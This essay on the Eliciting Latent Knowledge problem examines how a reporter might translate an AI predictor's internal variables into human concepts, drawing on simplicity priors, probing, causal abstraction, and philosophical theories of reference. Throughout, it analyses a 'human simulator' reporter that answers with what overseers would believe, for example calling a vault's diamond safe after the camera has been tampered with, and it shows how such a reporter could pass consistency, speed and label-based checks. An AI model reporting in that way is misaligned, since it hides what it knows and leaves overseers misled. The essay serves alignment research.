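The column for the intended translator assumes that no pattern has a description shorter than a list of its cells, but some concepts have much shorter descriptions. In the earlier write-up, the human concepts include "still life", which doesn't change, and "soup", which does. Humans rely on walls of still life to protect something valuable, and an adversary turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its cell counts constant. The human simulator reports that the wall is sound. The intended translator only has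 to check whether any cell changes from one step to the next, which takes a few lines of code for a wall of any size. So for concepts with a general definition in the predictor's terms, a preference for short descriptions may well favour the intended translator.

A specific pattern can also have a short description if a search fills in the details. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as quarks. They would tell it that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then search for a function that fits. The description must exclude the human simulator, or the search may return the simulator instead, and they don't know whether a suitable description exists. This approach also identifies diamond by its role in the human's model, so it can't distinguish two things with the same role, such as D and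 T in the model with two latent variables.

Another idea is to measure the combined length of the predictor and the translation. Given the human's model, a dictionary between that model and the predictor's contains a lot of information about the predictor, so a long dictionary could shorten the description of the predictor by nearly as much as it adds. The human simulator gives no such saving because it contains little information about the predictor beyond how the predictor represents video. But the saving disappears if the predictor already has a short description, as with the Game of Life, whose rules take three lines however large the grid is. A full predictor would also have to describe which starting states are likely, which could take much longer. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the idea work, though they consider the question open.

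### The fastest translation

The direct translator, which is the intended translation, can take longer to run than the simulator, even though it only looks up an answer while the simulator must do inference in the human's entire model. In the Game of Life, the lookup means comparing every cell of a pattern with the grid, so the time it takes grows in proportion to n. If the blocks that humans see grow along with the objects, the number of counts stays the same and human inference takes no longer than before. Christiano and colleagues assume that obtaining the counts takes little time. Adding up the cells in a block would also take time proportional to their number, so the assumption is fair only because the predictor has already worked out the counts for its forecast.

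A predictor with 10¹³ nodes raises the same difficulty, because almost any answer might require looking at a great many of them. If exact inference in the human's model were possible, it would take a fixed amount of computation, so direct translation from a large enough predictor would be slower than that inference.

Exact inference is not possible in general. For example, someone who sees an encrypted message can't feasibly work out the original text. The simulator can only do as much inference as it can manage, while the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage might grow as the predictor grows, so Christiano and colleagues see more hope in favoring fast reporters than in favoring those with short descriptions. This would require training questions that are hard for human inference, that the predictor has already solved, and whose answers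 people know. An encrypted message might not be suitable, because both reporters might fail to recover the text.

Adding the consistency checks described earlier doesn't clearly help, because the intermediate model that a reporter needs to cheat on them can be small. If the human's model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N. A reporter could run it many times and still use far less computation than a reporter that has to search a predictor of size 10¹² × N.

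Another problem with defining correctness by speed is that the average time per answer depends on which questions people ask, but whether "diamond" in a translation means diamond shouldn't. The direct translator could be faster on average if many of the questions involve encrypted messages, while the simulator could be faster if the questions are easy.

### Reading variables early

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on the video is suspicious, because the facts that produced the video were available earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation used to produce the variables it reads, as well as for its own computation.

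Suppose a robber uses a fake screen to hide the theft of the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer "no diamond" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because what a person will believe depends on that.

The counterexample reverses the order. A competent robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, nobody knows yet whether the diamond will stay, but the human is certain to think it has. A reporter can stop at this point if it answers "present" as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be there *or* the human will believe it is. The direct translator has to wait for the robber's decision.

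In the model with two latent variables, this reporter computes a OR b, with b standing for the rigged camera. It can read b first and needs a only when b is 0. If reading b costs c_b, reading a costs c_a, and b is 1 with probability p, the average cost is

c_b + (1 − p) c_a.

This is less than c_a, the computation needed to simply read a, whenever p × c_a is greater than c_b. If c_b is 1 and c_a is 10, tampering in just over 10 per cent of cases is enough. The answer is D = C, which the human simulator reports, and the reporter reaches it without waiting for the picture.

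Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's competition proposed several variations. One was to penalise the reporter for the number of variables it reads, but this fails in the same way, since predicting what the human will believe may take fewer variables than working out what is true. Another was to make the reporter read the same few variables every time. This fails for a predictor that keeps a list of statements in its own internal language, because no one can say in advance where on the list a given fact will be. Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state as far as possible while preserving the answers to a large set of human questions. The most efficient code might be one for the human's beliefs, since it can discard everything that has no meaning to a person. But computing that code may be infeasible, and the Center expects a practical compressor to translate directly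 in some places and imitate human inference in others.

### Simple in which language?

So far, "length" has meant length in some unspecified programming language. Let K_U(f) be the length of the shortest program for a function f in language U. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every f,

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c.

The constant c is roughly the length of a program in one language that interprets the other. It hardly matters when one description is millions of bits longer than another. But if the lengths of two translations differ by less than c, one may be shorter in U and the other in V. In principle, someone could design a language with a one-symbol instruction for "do what a human would infer".

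In the model with two latent variables, a small change is enough to alter how the translations rank by simplicity. Complexity here is the number of logic gates a translation must add to the variables the predictor stores.

| Translation | If the predictor stores a and b | If it stores a and v = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: D = a, T = b | 0 gates | 1 gate (T = a XOR v) |
| Swapped: D = b, T = a | 0 gates | 1 gate (D = a XOR v) |
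| Mixed: D = a, T = a XOR b | 1 gate | 0 gates |

In the first case, simplicity eliminates the mixed translation, which the intervention tests couldn't do, but leaves a tie between the intended and swapped translations. In the second case, it eliminates the intended translation and selects the mixed one, which is incorrect. Exchanging D and T in the mixed translation adds no gates, so those two versions also tie. The human simulator, D = C and T = 0, needs no gates in either case because the predictor already computes C, so only the other tests exclude it.

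Neither b nor a XOR b is inherently the simple one, because the relation between them is symmetric. If v = a XOR b, then b = a XOR v, so each is a compound in the language that has the other as a basic term.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about induction with the invented word "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) defines as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t was both green and grue, yet people expect later emeralds to be green. "Grue" looks artificial to us because its definition mentions a time. "Green" would look artificial for the same reason to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t or green after it), because they would define "green" as grue before t or bleen after it.

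The logic is the same as in the table. For things that are either green or blue, let G be 1 if the thing is green and L be 1 if the time is later than t. Then "grue" is G XOR L, and "green" is grue XOR L. The mixed translation's T behaves like "grue" in that it is right about tampering whenever the diamond is missing and wrong whenever the diamond is there.

Goodman considered several ways to rule out "grue" and concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched, meaning people have long used it in successful predictions. Entrenchment doesn't settle a translation, even if it settles which words people should use. It explains why the human's model contains "tampering" and not "diamond XOR tampering", but the predictor's variables have no history of human use. They could be entrenched only in the sense that training happened to produce them.

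*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) criticises entrenchment on other grounds. An old model with many ad hoc corrections is more entrenched than a new model that is simple and accurate, but scientists are right to prefer the new one. The paper proposes that directly measurable properties constrain the language enough to make conciseness meaningful. It allows that a colour detector and a clock can reveal whether something is grue, but argues that designing a new measuring device is much harder than inventing a new word.

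This is a sensible way to limit the choice of language, and it would help if the vault had a reliable record of tampering. Then b would be measurable, and a language built on measurements would have a short word for it. But when the camera is the only instrument, the measurable property is C, which equals a OR b and also equals a OR v, so the measurement gives no reason to count b as simpler than v. Someone could also hold that some properties are natural regardless of what people measure or say, but that adds a criterion beyond simplicity.

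Smoothness depends on the representation in the same way. One entrant to the ELK competition proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes slightly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the robber takes 1 second to put up the fake screen, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator gives nearly the same answer throughout. But similar predictor states can represent very different worlds. If the predictor stores sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what that state represents, so the direct translator's answer has to change abruptly.

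The problem with gates also arises in a trained network. A language model trained on records of Othello games seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but, as Geiger and colleagues mention, that finding was later challenged. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear map can recover the board if it labels each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. A disc is the current player's when its colour matches theirs, so one XNOR gate converts either description into the other. Whether the network's representation of the board counts as simple therefore depends on which pair of labels the researcher starts with.

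### Evidence for a translation, or what makes it correct?

Someone might prefer a simple translation for two reasons. Simplicity may be evidence that a translation is correct, even though something else makes it correct. Or "correct" may just mean "the simplest translation that passes the tests".

There is a strong argument for treating simplicity as evidence, because a simple translation is unlikely to pass many tests by luck. Suppose a translation takes k bits to describe and passes m independent yes-or-no tests, each of which a random map would pass half the time. There are at most 2ᵏ maps with descriptions of that length, so the expected number that pass every test by luck is at most 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ. For a description of 100 bits and 1,000 tests, this is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Describing the translation in another language might add a few hundred bits, but passing by luck would still be extremely unlikely. If the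 description were a million bits long, passing the same tests would not rule out luck.

This argument rules out accidental success, but the main rivals succeed for other reasons, and both can be very short. The swapped translation passes because the model is symmetric, and the human simulator matches people's answers because it reproduces their reasoning.

The Game of Life is a counterexample to defining the correct translation as the simplest one, because we already know which pattern of cells is which object. If the objects grow from 100 cells to a million, the intended translation is still correct even though it becomes longer than an alternative. A defender of the definition could keep the intended translation short by choosing a language that has the patterns as basic terms, but they would already have to know the translation to choose that language.

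In trained networks too, a simple account can reproduce a result and still be wrong about what produced it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into many small components and tests which ones matter when the model continues "The princess lost" with "her". The whole model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six components raises this to 0.895, and those six form two easily understood pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other uses the verb to predict a pronoun. The six components also give the right answer for "The lady lost".

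The researchers then used an optimiser to vary the supposedly unimportant components in the most damaging way it could find, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 components, selected to withstand such attacks, kept it at 0.443. The six components are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts that suppress other continuations. The larger set is also incomplete, since the probability is still lower than in the whole model. This experiment concerns how a network computes an answer, so it doesn't directly test a translation of the network's variables. But it counts against assuming that the shortest account that works, and even generalises a little, is the faithful one.

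### Trading accuracy against complexity

Interpretability researchers have faced this choice for years with probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal state. A flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, so high accuracy alone is little evidence that the network encodes the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes between what can be computed from a representation and what the representation encodes. The human simulator is an extreme case of the first, since it computes human beliefs from a forecast.

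One response is to give the probe a control task with random labels. If it learns these nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is better evidence about the probe than about the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces this method to Hewitt and Liang in 2019, and reports later arguments that researchers should judge accuracy together with complexity. Control tasks detect memorisation well, but they don't detect a human simulator, which can reproduce human answers accurately even if it learns random labels poorly.

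Minimum description length, which Voita and Titov applied to probes in 2020, appears to offer a principled way to weigh a translation's simplicity against its accuracy. It selects the translation with the shortest total length, counting both its description and a list of its errors. In a set of a million labels, identifying one error takes about 20 bits, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. If the intended translation's description is 10,000 bits longer than the human simulator's, the intended translation is selected only if it avoids more than about 500 errors that the simulator makes.

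The method has a principled way to convert errors into bits, but it counts any disagreement with people's labels as an error. When tampering fools the labelers, their label agrees with the simulator, and the method adds 20 bits to the intended translation's total even though its answer is correct. If the labelers leave out every case they aren't sure of, neither the simulator nor the intended translation makes errors, and the shorter one wins.

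The same trade-off applies to the alignment maps used in intervention tests, since unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) write that the literature on probes never solved this problem and that they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Still, one of their results suggests that a map's complexity is informative. As a language model learned to identify indirect objects, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify the intuition. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

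Geiger and colleagues report that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations, although in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with such a representation in a pretrained large language model. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues later found show that limiting translations to linear maps isn't safe either.

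Other recent work identifies the need for a limit but doesn't supply one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a very complex abstraction would be pointless, because the network is already a causal model. It also describes a minimality criterion for circuits, which requires every part to make a difference in some context. This criterion can't choose between two maps that both meet it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its measure alone doesn't exclude contrived maps that are complex enough to pass. It recommends using non-overlapping groups of variables and intervening on several variables at once, which reduces the problem. It leaves a full account of parsimony to future work.

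Complexity theory offers a more promising limit. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess if we label its states suitably. To use the waterfall to play, we would need an efficient procedure that encodes a chess position as a state of the water and reads a good move from the result. Aaronson conjectures that any such procedure could be replaced by one that plays equally well, with similar time and memory, and never consults the waterfall, so the encoding procedure would be computing the moves.

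The corresponding test for a translation would be whether some procedure that takes equally little computation gives the same answers without using the latent variables. This test rules out the ordinary human simulator, which needs only the actions and the video, and it compares the computation two procedures need without setting an arbitrary limit on either. It doesn't rule out the swapped translation, which reads a latent variable just as the intended one does. The result also depends on how the problem is encoded, as Aaronson acknowledges in a footnote, since factoring would be trivial if numbers came as lists of their prime factors. Likewise, if a predictor happened to store a variable for "what the human will believe", a reporter could read the simulator's answer from that variable, perhaps with less computation than human inference would take.

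No one has justified a general threshold for how complex a translation may be, and ARC's counterexamples show why one may not exist. If the intended translation is more complex than the human simulator, any limit high enough to allow the intended translation also allows the simulator. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues advised deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. For a predictor whose variables nobody understands, that belief would need some basis other than the simplicity of the map.

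## Does reference to the same world fix the translation?

The criteria so far compare the predictor with the human's model and use nothing outside the two models except the observations they share. But both models are about the same vault, which either contains a diamond or doesn't. Christiano and colleagues rely on this in a footnote, where they suggest translating by way of reality. They reason that each model predicts well because some real correspondence connects it to the world, and that the direct translator should follow the predictor's correspondence to the world and then the human's correspondence back to the human's model.

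*ELK Thought Dump* compares this kind of correspondence to the scale and key of a map, which relate marks on paper to the ground. Someone with two maps of the same island, drawn in different symbols, can translate between them using both keys. A predictor comes without a key, so the suggestion needs an account of what would make a key the right one.

### Two maps through the world

Let α take each state of the predictor to the state of the world it represents, and let β take each state of the world to the values the human's variables should then have. The intended translation is

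φ = β ∘ α,

which means applying α first and then β. A real predictor's state leaves most of the world open, so α should really give a set of possible worlds, or probabilities over them. For small examples, a single world is enough.

In the model with two latent variables, let d be 1 if there really is a diamond in the vault, and let t be 1 if someone really has tampered with the camera. The predictor's unlabelled variables are x and y. Each of the two maps can match its variables up in either of two ways:

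| | Human's variables: D = d, T = t | Human's variables: D = t, T = d |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's variables: d = x, t = y | D = x, T = y | D = y, T = x |
| Predictor's variables: d = y, t = x | D = y, T = x | D = x, T = y |

If x stands for the diamond and D means "diamond", the top left cell gives the intended translation. Getting one map wrong gives the swapped translation, and getting both wrong gives the intended one by accident. The composition therefore distinguishes the two translations only if something else has already fixed α and β. Until then it excludes no translation, because β is one-to-one here and choosing α = β⁻¹ ∘ φ gives any translation φ. For example, an α that sets d = x OR y and t = 0 gives the human simulator.

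If something does settle the two maps, this criterion avoids several earlier problems. It doesn't count the human's mistakes against the intended translation, because β requires only that the person's word refer to diamonds, even if their beliefs about diamonds are wrong. The observer who has never thought of tampering can still be correctly told that the diamond is gone. How the predictor stores its information doesn't matter either. If it stores x and v = x XOR y, then α sets d = x and t = x XOR v, and the composition is still the intended translation, although counting logic gates favoured the mixed translation.

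### Descriptions and causes

An old theory holds that a term refers to whatever fits the descriptions people associate with it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who declares that Jack the Ripper did certain things. If one person did those things, the name refers to that person. Several terms can also get their referents together, as when the detective decides that Jack did some of the murders, Jill did the rest, and the two are related in a certain way.

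This can't settle the translation for the model with two latent variables. The only description of D or T in terms of the picture is "one of two conditions, either of which puts a diamond in the picture". Lewis says that a term with two equally good candidates refers equally to both.

Causal theories instead explain what a name refers to by its history. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to the person at the start of a chain of speakers. Someone names a baby, and others pick up the name from one another, each intending to use it for the same person. Later speakers can refer to that person even if most of their beliefs about the person are false.

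Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, made a similar argument about substances. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could be in the same psychological state when they said "water" and still refer to different liquids.

Another example in the paper is closer to the swapped translation. Most people can't tell aluminium from molybdenum. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is the common metal used to make pans, and the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum" are swapped. A correct translation between the two languages must exchange the words, even though nothing in the heads of ordinary speakers reveals this. Unlike the structural criteria, causal theories can therefore distinguish x from y even when exchanging them leaves every rule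 in the model unchanged.

The predictor makes forecasts, so when the tampering variable, b, becomes 1, nobody has tampered with anything yet, and nobody ever will if the planner rejects the plan. The plan and the earlier footage cause b to be 1. A causal theory therefore has to be based on the history of training. Certain plans led to tampering, the tampering produced footage, and training adjusted the weights until b became 1 for such plans. If tampering is at the start of this chain for b, and diamonds are at the start of the chain for a, then α is settled and the swapped translation is wrong. This can be true even if nobody knows the history, so a causal theory could define a correct translation that nobody is able to identify.

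The causal chain from a diamond to the training data has many links. The diamond reflected light into the camera, the sensor turned the light into numbers, and the numbers went into a data set. Suppose every training case had a diamond both in the vault and in the picture, or in neither, and a predictor's latent variable m was 1 in the first kind of case and 0 in the second. Then someone removes the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, and m is 1. The predictor has made a mistake if m refers to the diamond, but not if m refers to the image. The causal chain runs through both, so it doesn't determine which one m refers to.

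Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. But the dominant source of most people's beliefs about electrons may be textbooks, so his proposal needs a further condition on which kinds of source count. Researchers could also look for the predictor's counterpart of a naming ceremony by recording when each variable first appears in training and which examples produce it. For m, diamonds and images of diamonds would appear together in that record.

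A causal account handles partly mistaken human concepts better. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the answer to "was there miasma?" should intuitively be yes, because something real causes the outbreaks that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner targeted everyone on the guest list, the answer should be no, even though people would infer miasma from the pattern. Both answers follow if "miasma" refers to whatever usually causes such outbreaks. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this case, because they think the concept has too little content for questions about it to be unambiguous.

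### What a variable has the function of tracking

A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea each used such functions to explain how an internal state can be about something and still be wrong.

Dretske holds that a state gets the function of indicating something when learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. For Millikan, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the systems that use the state to do their job in the normal way. Shea bases content on the correlations, or other relations to the world, that explain how a system succeeds at the tasks for which learning or selection has shaped it.

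The usual example is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including pellets that an experimenter flicks past. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the snap means roughly "food", because only food lets the frog's digestive system perform its function, so the state is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

Training shapes the predictor as evolution shapes the frog, but a frog that catches no flies goes hungry, whereas training doesn't penalize the predictor for a missing diamond as long as the picture shows one. The parts of the predictor that use m to produce a forecast succeed whenever the picture shows a diamond. On Millikan's account, m is therefore about the picture, and translating it as "diamond" is wrong. This seems right, because a predictor with nothing better than m has no variable for the diamond, and a good criterion should allow for that.

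The same reasoning causes trouble for a and b. The rule C = a OR b uses them in the same way, and either can serve its function when the picture shows a diamond. If what a variable represents depends only on how the rest of the predictor uses it, then a and b are both about the picture, and neither can be translated as "tampering".

Considering what turns the variables on helps fix the translation. If the four states are equally common, b matches tampering in all four but the picture in only three, since b is 0 when a real diamond produces the picture. The correlation with tampering also helps explain the predictor's success, because the predictor gets the picture right by working out two separate causes. If both variables just tracked the picture, one would be enough. Shea's and Dretske's accounts can both use this kind of reason to say that b is about tampering and a is about the diamond,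 which rules out the swap.

We can't make the same argument for m, because m matches the diamond and the image equally well in every case that shaped it. The result for b also depends on the range of cases. If every instance of tampering in training began with repeated access to one location in memory, b would match "accesses that location" just as well as "tampering". The two would differ once a planner found another way to tamper, and a functional account would then have to choose between them using a training history in which they never differed.

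### Signs that a model knows something

Christiano and colleagues list signs, rather than define knowledge, to make it clear when a model knew the right answer and gave another. They consider a question about some fact Z, to which the model answers A when A′ is the better answer. The signs must hold together. The question must clearly be about something real, A and A′ must differ greatly, and the person asking must roughly understand how Z affects what they can observe. The model must understand how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say in hypothetical cases, and it must answer correctly when people can work out Z for themselves.

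The remaining signs connect the model to the world. The best output must depend on Z. Some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation must cause the model's low loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On the input in question, the same feature must also make the model's output do much better in the real world than it would have if A had been the better answer.

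These signs resemble a functional theory of content because they require a correlation that the model uses. This requirement also rules out the swap. If a is correlated with the diamond and b with tampering, a reporter that translates a as tampering and b as the diamond plainly misreports the information in the model.

The last sign gives odd results in the model with two latent variables, because whether the forecast depends on a fact varies with the state:

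| Actual state | Would the picture change if the diamond's presence changed? | Would the picture change if the tampering changed? |
|---|---|---|
| No diamond, camera sound | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond, camera sound | Yes | No |
| No diamond, tampering | No | Yes |
| Diamond, tampering | No | No |

In the third row, a thief has the diamond and the camera shows a fake. If the diamond had still been there, the picture would have been the same and the forecast just as good. So the last sign is present for tampering but absent for the diamond, even though a is 0 and has its usual meaning. The sign would return for the diamond if the forecast ran long enough to include the fake screen ripping.

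If a definition of correct translation required the last sign, "diamond" would have a correct translation in some states and none in others. This is not an objection to how Christiano and colleagues use the signs, because they deny that the signs are necessary for knowledge, and an honest answer about tampering would be enough to make someone reject the plan.

Dropping the last sign brings back the difficulty with m. The correlation between m and the diamond contributes to a low loss only because diamonds produce images, and the correlation between m and the image contributes more directly. The requirement of causal responsibility needs a rule for choosing between these two correlations.

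### Why the answers fit together

The proposal to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent, and not just whether they are, also appeals to a shared world. Christiano and colleagues suggest treating the following hypothesis, H, as one possible explanation: the predictor and the human are reasoning about the same reality, and the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models that correspond to the same part of it. Suppose someone finds a reason R for the reporter's consistency, such as a chain of connections inside the predictor. By Bayes' rule,

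Pr(H | R) / Pr(not H | R) = [Pr(R | H) / Pr(R | not H)] × [Pr(H) / Pr(not H)].

If a randomly chosen reporter has one chance in a million of being a correct match, H is more likely than not only if R is more than about a million times as likely when H is true as when it is false. The human simulator does badly on this test because its search would find a consistent story whether or not H was true, so once someone notices the search, consistency is only weak evidence for the reporter.

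An example with a chair shows what a good reason might look like. An AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced it with a chair chosen to look identical, it looks the same for a different reason, and Christiano and colleagues hold that saying that nothing has happened would be clearly wrong.

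This could help where comparing dynamics failed, with fakes that behave exactly as people expect a safe diamond to behave. A fake keeps looking like a diamond because someone designed it to, which a real diamond doesn't need. A predictor that correctly predicts the fake's appearance plausibly represents that extra work. The translation can then use the difference in explanation to distinguish the two, even when their sequences of pictures are identical.

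The test doesn't separate the intended translation from the swapped one if the predictor is symmetric. The two translations start with the same prior probability and have the same internal reasons for being consistent. Since H can be true of at most one of them, neither can reach a probability above 1/2. Facts about causes outside the predictor could break the tie, but then those facts would be what distinguishes the translations. H also assumes that there is such a thing as corresponding to the same part of reality. The test may provide good evidence for a translation, but it doesn't explain what makes the translation correct.

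### Putnam's argument

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) drew almost the same diagram as the one behind the footnote, with arrows from the terms of two languages to the pieces of a single world. He noted that such arrows would determine a unique translation that preserves reference, but argued that nothing can single out the arrows.

Putnam's argument starts with an ideal theory, which is consistent, simple and elegant, and agrees with every observation anyone could make. Logicians have proved that any consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of items and relations that makes all its sentences true. Putnam takes a model with as many items as the world has pieces, pairs each item with a piece in any way, and carries the model's relations over to the pieces. Every sentence of the theory is true of the world under this interpretation, and Putnam asks what could make it the wrong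 one. Simplicity and elegance can't rule it out, because they are properties of the theory rather than of an interpretation.

PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the simplest version, which rearranges the objects that words refer to, so that "cat" might apply to cherries. For example, a world might contain two objects, a diamond (object 1) and a screen (object 2), and a theory might consist of three sentences: the diamond is carbon, the screen is not carbon, and the diamond is behind the screen.

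| Term | Usual interpretation | Rearranged interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | object 1 | object 2 |
| "the screen" | object 2 | object 1 |
| "carbon" | true of object 1 only | true of object 2 only |
| "behind" | holds from object 1 to object 2 | holds from object 2 to object 1 |

All three sentences are true under both interpretations. Unlike the swap of D and T, this rearrangement doesn't require any symmetry. The diamond and the screen play different roles in the theory, but the rearrangement compensates by changing what "carbon" and "behind" mean. The structural criteria prevented this by holding the predictor's actual causal relations fixed. Unrestricted alignment maps allowed something similar again, because they could supply relations that the network lacked.

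Putnam argues that a causal theory of reference does not solve the problem. On such a theory, "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds, not screens, cause people to say "diamond". Putnam replies that how "causes" comes to refer to one relation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" comes to refer to cats. In the example, we can add the sentence "the diamond causes people to say 'diamond'" and make it true by interpreting "causes" as a relation that holds between the screen and those utterances. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" reply, because it treats any proposed constraint as one more sentence to interpret.

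The standard answer, which Lewis gives and partly credits to Michael Devitt, is that a causal theory requires a word and its referent to stand in the causal relation. It doesn't require a sentence about causation to be true under some interpretation. The rearranged interpretation makes the sentence true but fails the requirement, because screens do not in fact cause people to say "diamond". A sceptic can always ask what the words in this answer refer to, and no reply will satisfy them, but Lewis points out that this shows only that the sceptic will win the dispute, not that the sceptic is right.

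This answer convincingly shows that a real relation could settle α, but it doesn't show that causation is the right relation, and the difficulty with m remains. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, writes that a realist must still explain what makes an interpretation the intended one, beyond its agreement with every observation and theoretical requirement. Lewis preferred to restrict which things are eligible to be referents, which is a different criterion.

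Putnam also concluded that people don't need to single out an interpretation of a language they already use. Within English, "'cow' refers to cows" is trivially true. If he is right, this settles β, since the person who asks about the diamond already uses the word "diamond". But it doesn't settle α, because nobody uses the predictor's latent variables as a language.

The same paper has an example in which more than one translation seems to preserve reference to the same world. One theory of a line includes points, while another has only line segments and constructs each point from a set of segments that shrink towards a location. The segments might have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. If only one translation preserved reference, one of these constructions would have to be what "point" really means, which Putnam finds hard to believe. The choice would be harmless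 in the vault, because both translations put every point in the same place. Willard Van Orman Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of translation suggests that the choice matters more in some other cases.

### Newman's objection

Max Newman had made much the same point half a century earlier. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that people know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not the things or relations themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing. *Is Structure Not Enough* states the objection as a dilemma in which Russell's claim is either trivial or false.

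If we know only that some relation among the things in the world has a given structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains. For example, any three things have a relation that links them in a row. For a spoon, a tree and the Moon, the set of pairs {(spoon, tree), (tree, Moon)} is one. In general, n things have 2^(n²) two-place relations, or 512 for three things, and every structure possible on n things occurs among them.

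The objection attracted little notice until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985 in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that the objection extends to every version of the causal theory of perception, not just Russell's. A predictor that learns about a vault only through a camera is in a similar position to Russell's perceiver.

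For translation, the objection means that a match in structure matters only if the relations on both sides are real. It is easy to find some relation among a predictor's states that mirrors the human's model. Matching the dependencies that the predictor actually computes is much harder, but it still shows only that the two models are alike. To say that either model is about the vault, we also need some relation between that model and the vault.

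### Labels are more theory

Putnam's argument has a more practical application to ELK. People's labelled answers correspond to the theory, the predictor's latent variables to the things in the world, and the reporter to an interpretation that assigns words to those variables. Training searches for an interpretation that makes the labelled answers true. Many interpretations are likely to do so, and most of them will assign words to the wrong variables.

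A reporter could even construct its interpretation as it goes along. It would first predict what a person would answer, then assign words to the predictor's variables in whatever way made that answer true. Given enough variables and a consistent set of answers, some assignment will always work. The reporter would be honest in the narrow sense that its answers were always true under its own interpretation, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator.

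More labels don't necessarily help, because a label that follows logically from earlier ones rules out no interpretation that fits them. Requiring the reporter to use one dictionary for all questions is a stronger restriction, but the swapped translation meets it.

Someone who defines correctness can use Lewis's answer to Putnam, because a definition can require a causal relation between variables and things even if nobody can check it. The answer isn't available to someone who relies on labels, because they can impose that requirement only by stating it, and the reporter would then have to interpret that statement too.

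Perfectly accurate labels would also be the wrong target for the translation. Suppose the predictor mistakenly expects a theft to fail, and an infallible inspector reports that it succeeded. The intended translation should give D = 1, because that is what the predictor's state implies about the world, but the inspector's label is D = 0. So α has to map each state of the predictor to the way the world would be if the predictor were right, not to the way the world actually is. A theory of content then has to explain what it means for the predictor to be right when nobody has interpreted its variables.

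## Do natural concepts single out one translation?

A theory of content needs a way to choose between candidates that fit equally well, such as a diamond and the image of one. One hope is that some ways of dividing up the world are better than others, whoever does the dividing, and that any good predictor will find the better ones because they make prediction easier. If people have found them too, the correct translation pairs each human concept with the predictor's version of the same division.

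Some everyday evidence supports this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. Trained networks also contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, which would be surprising if all ways of dividing up the world were equally good.

### Natural properties

The philosophical version of the idea comes from David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Lewis counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties and sharing one means very little. He therefore singles out a minority of properties as natural. These make things resemble one another and account for what they can cause. To use an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* (2013), Lewis would count negative charge as far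 more natural than the property of either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon.

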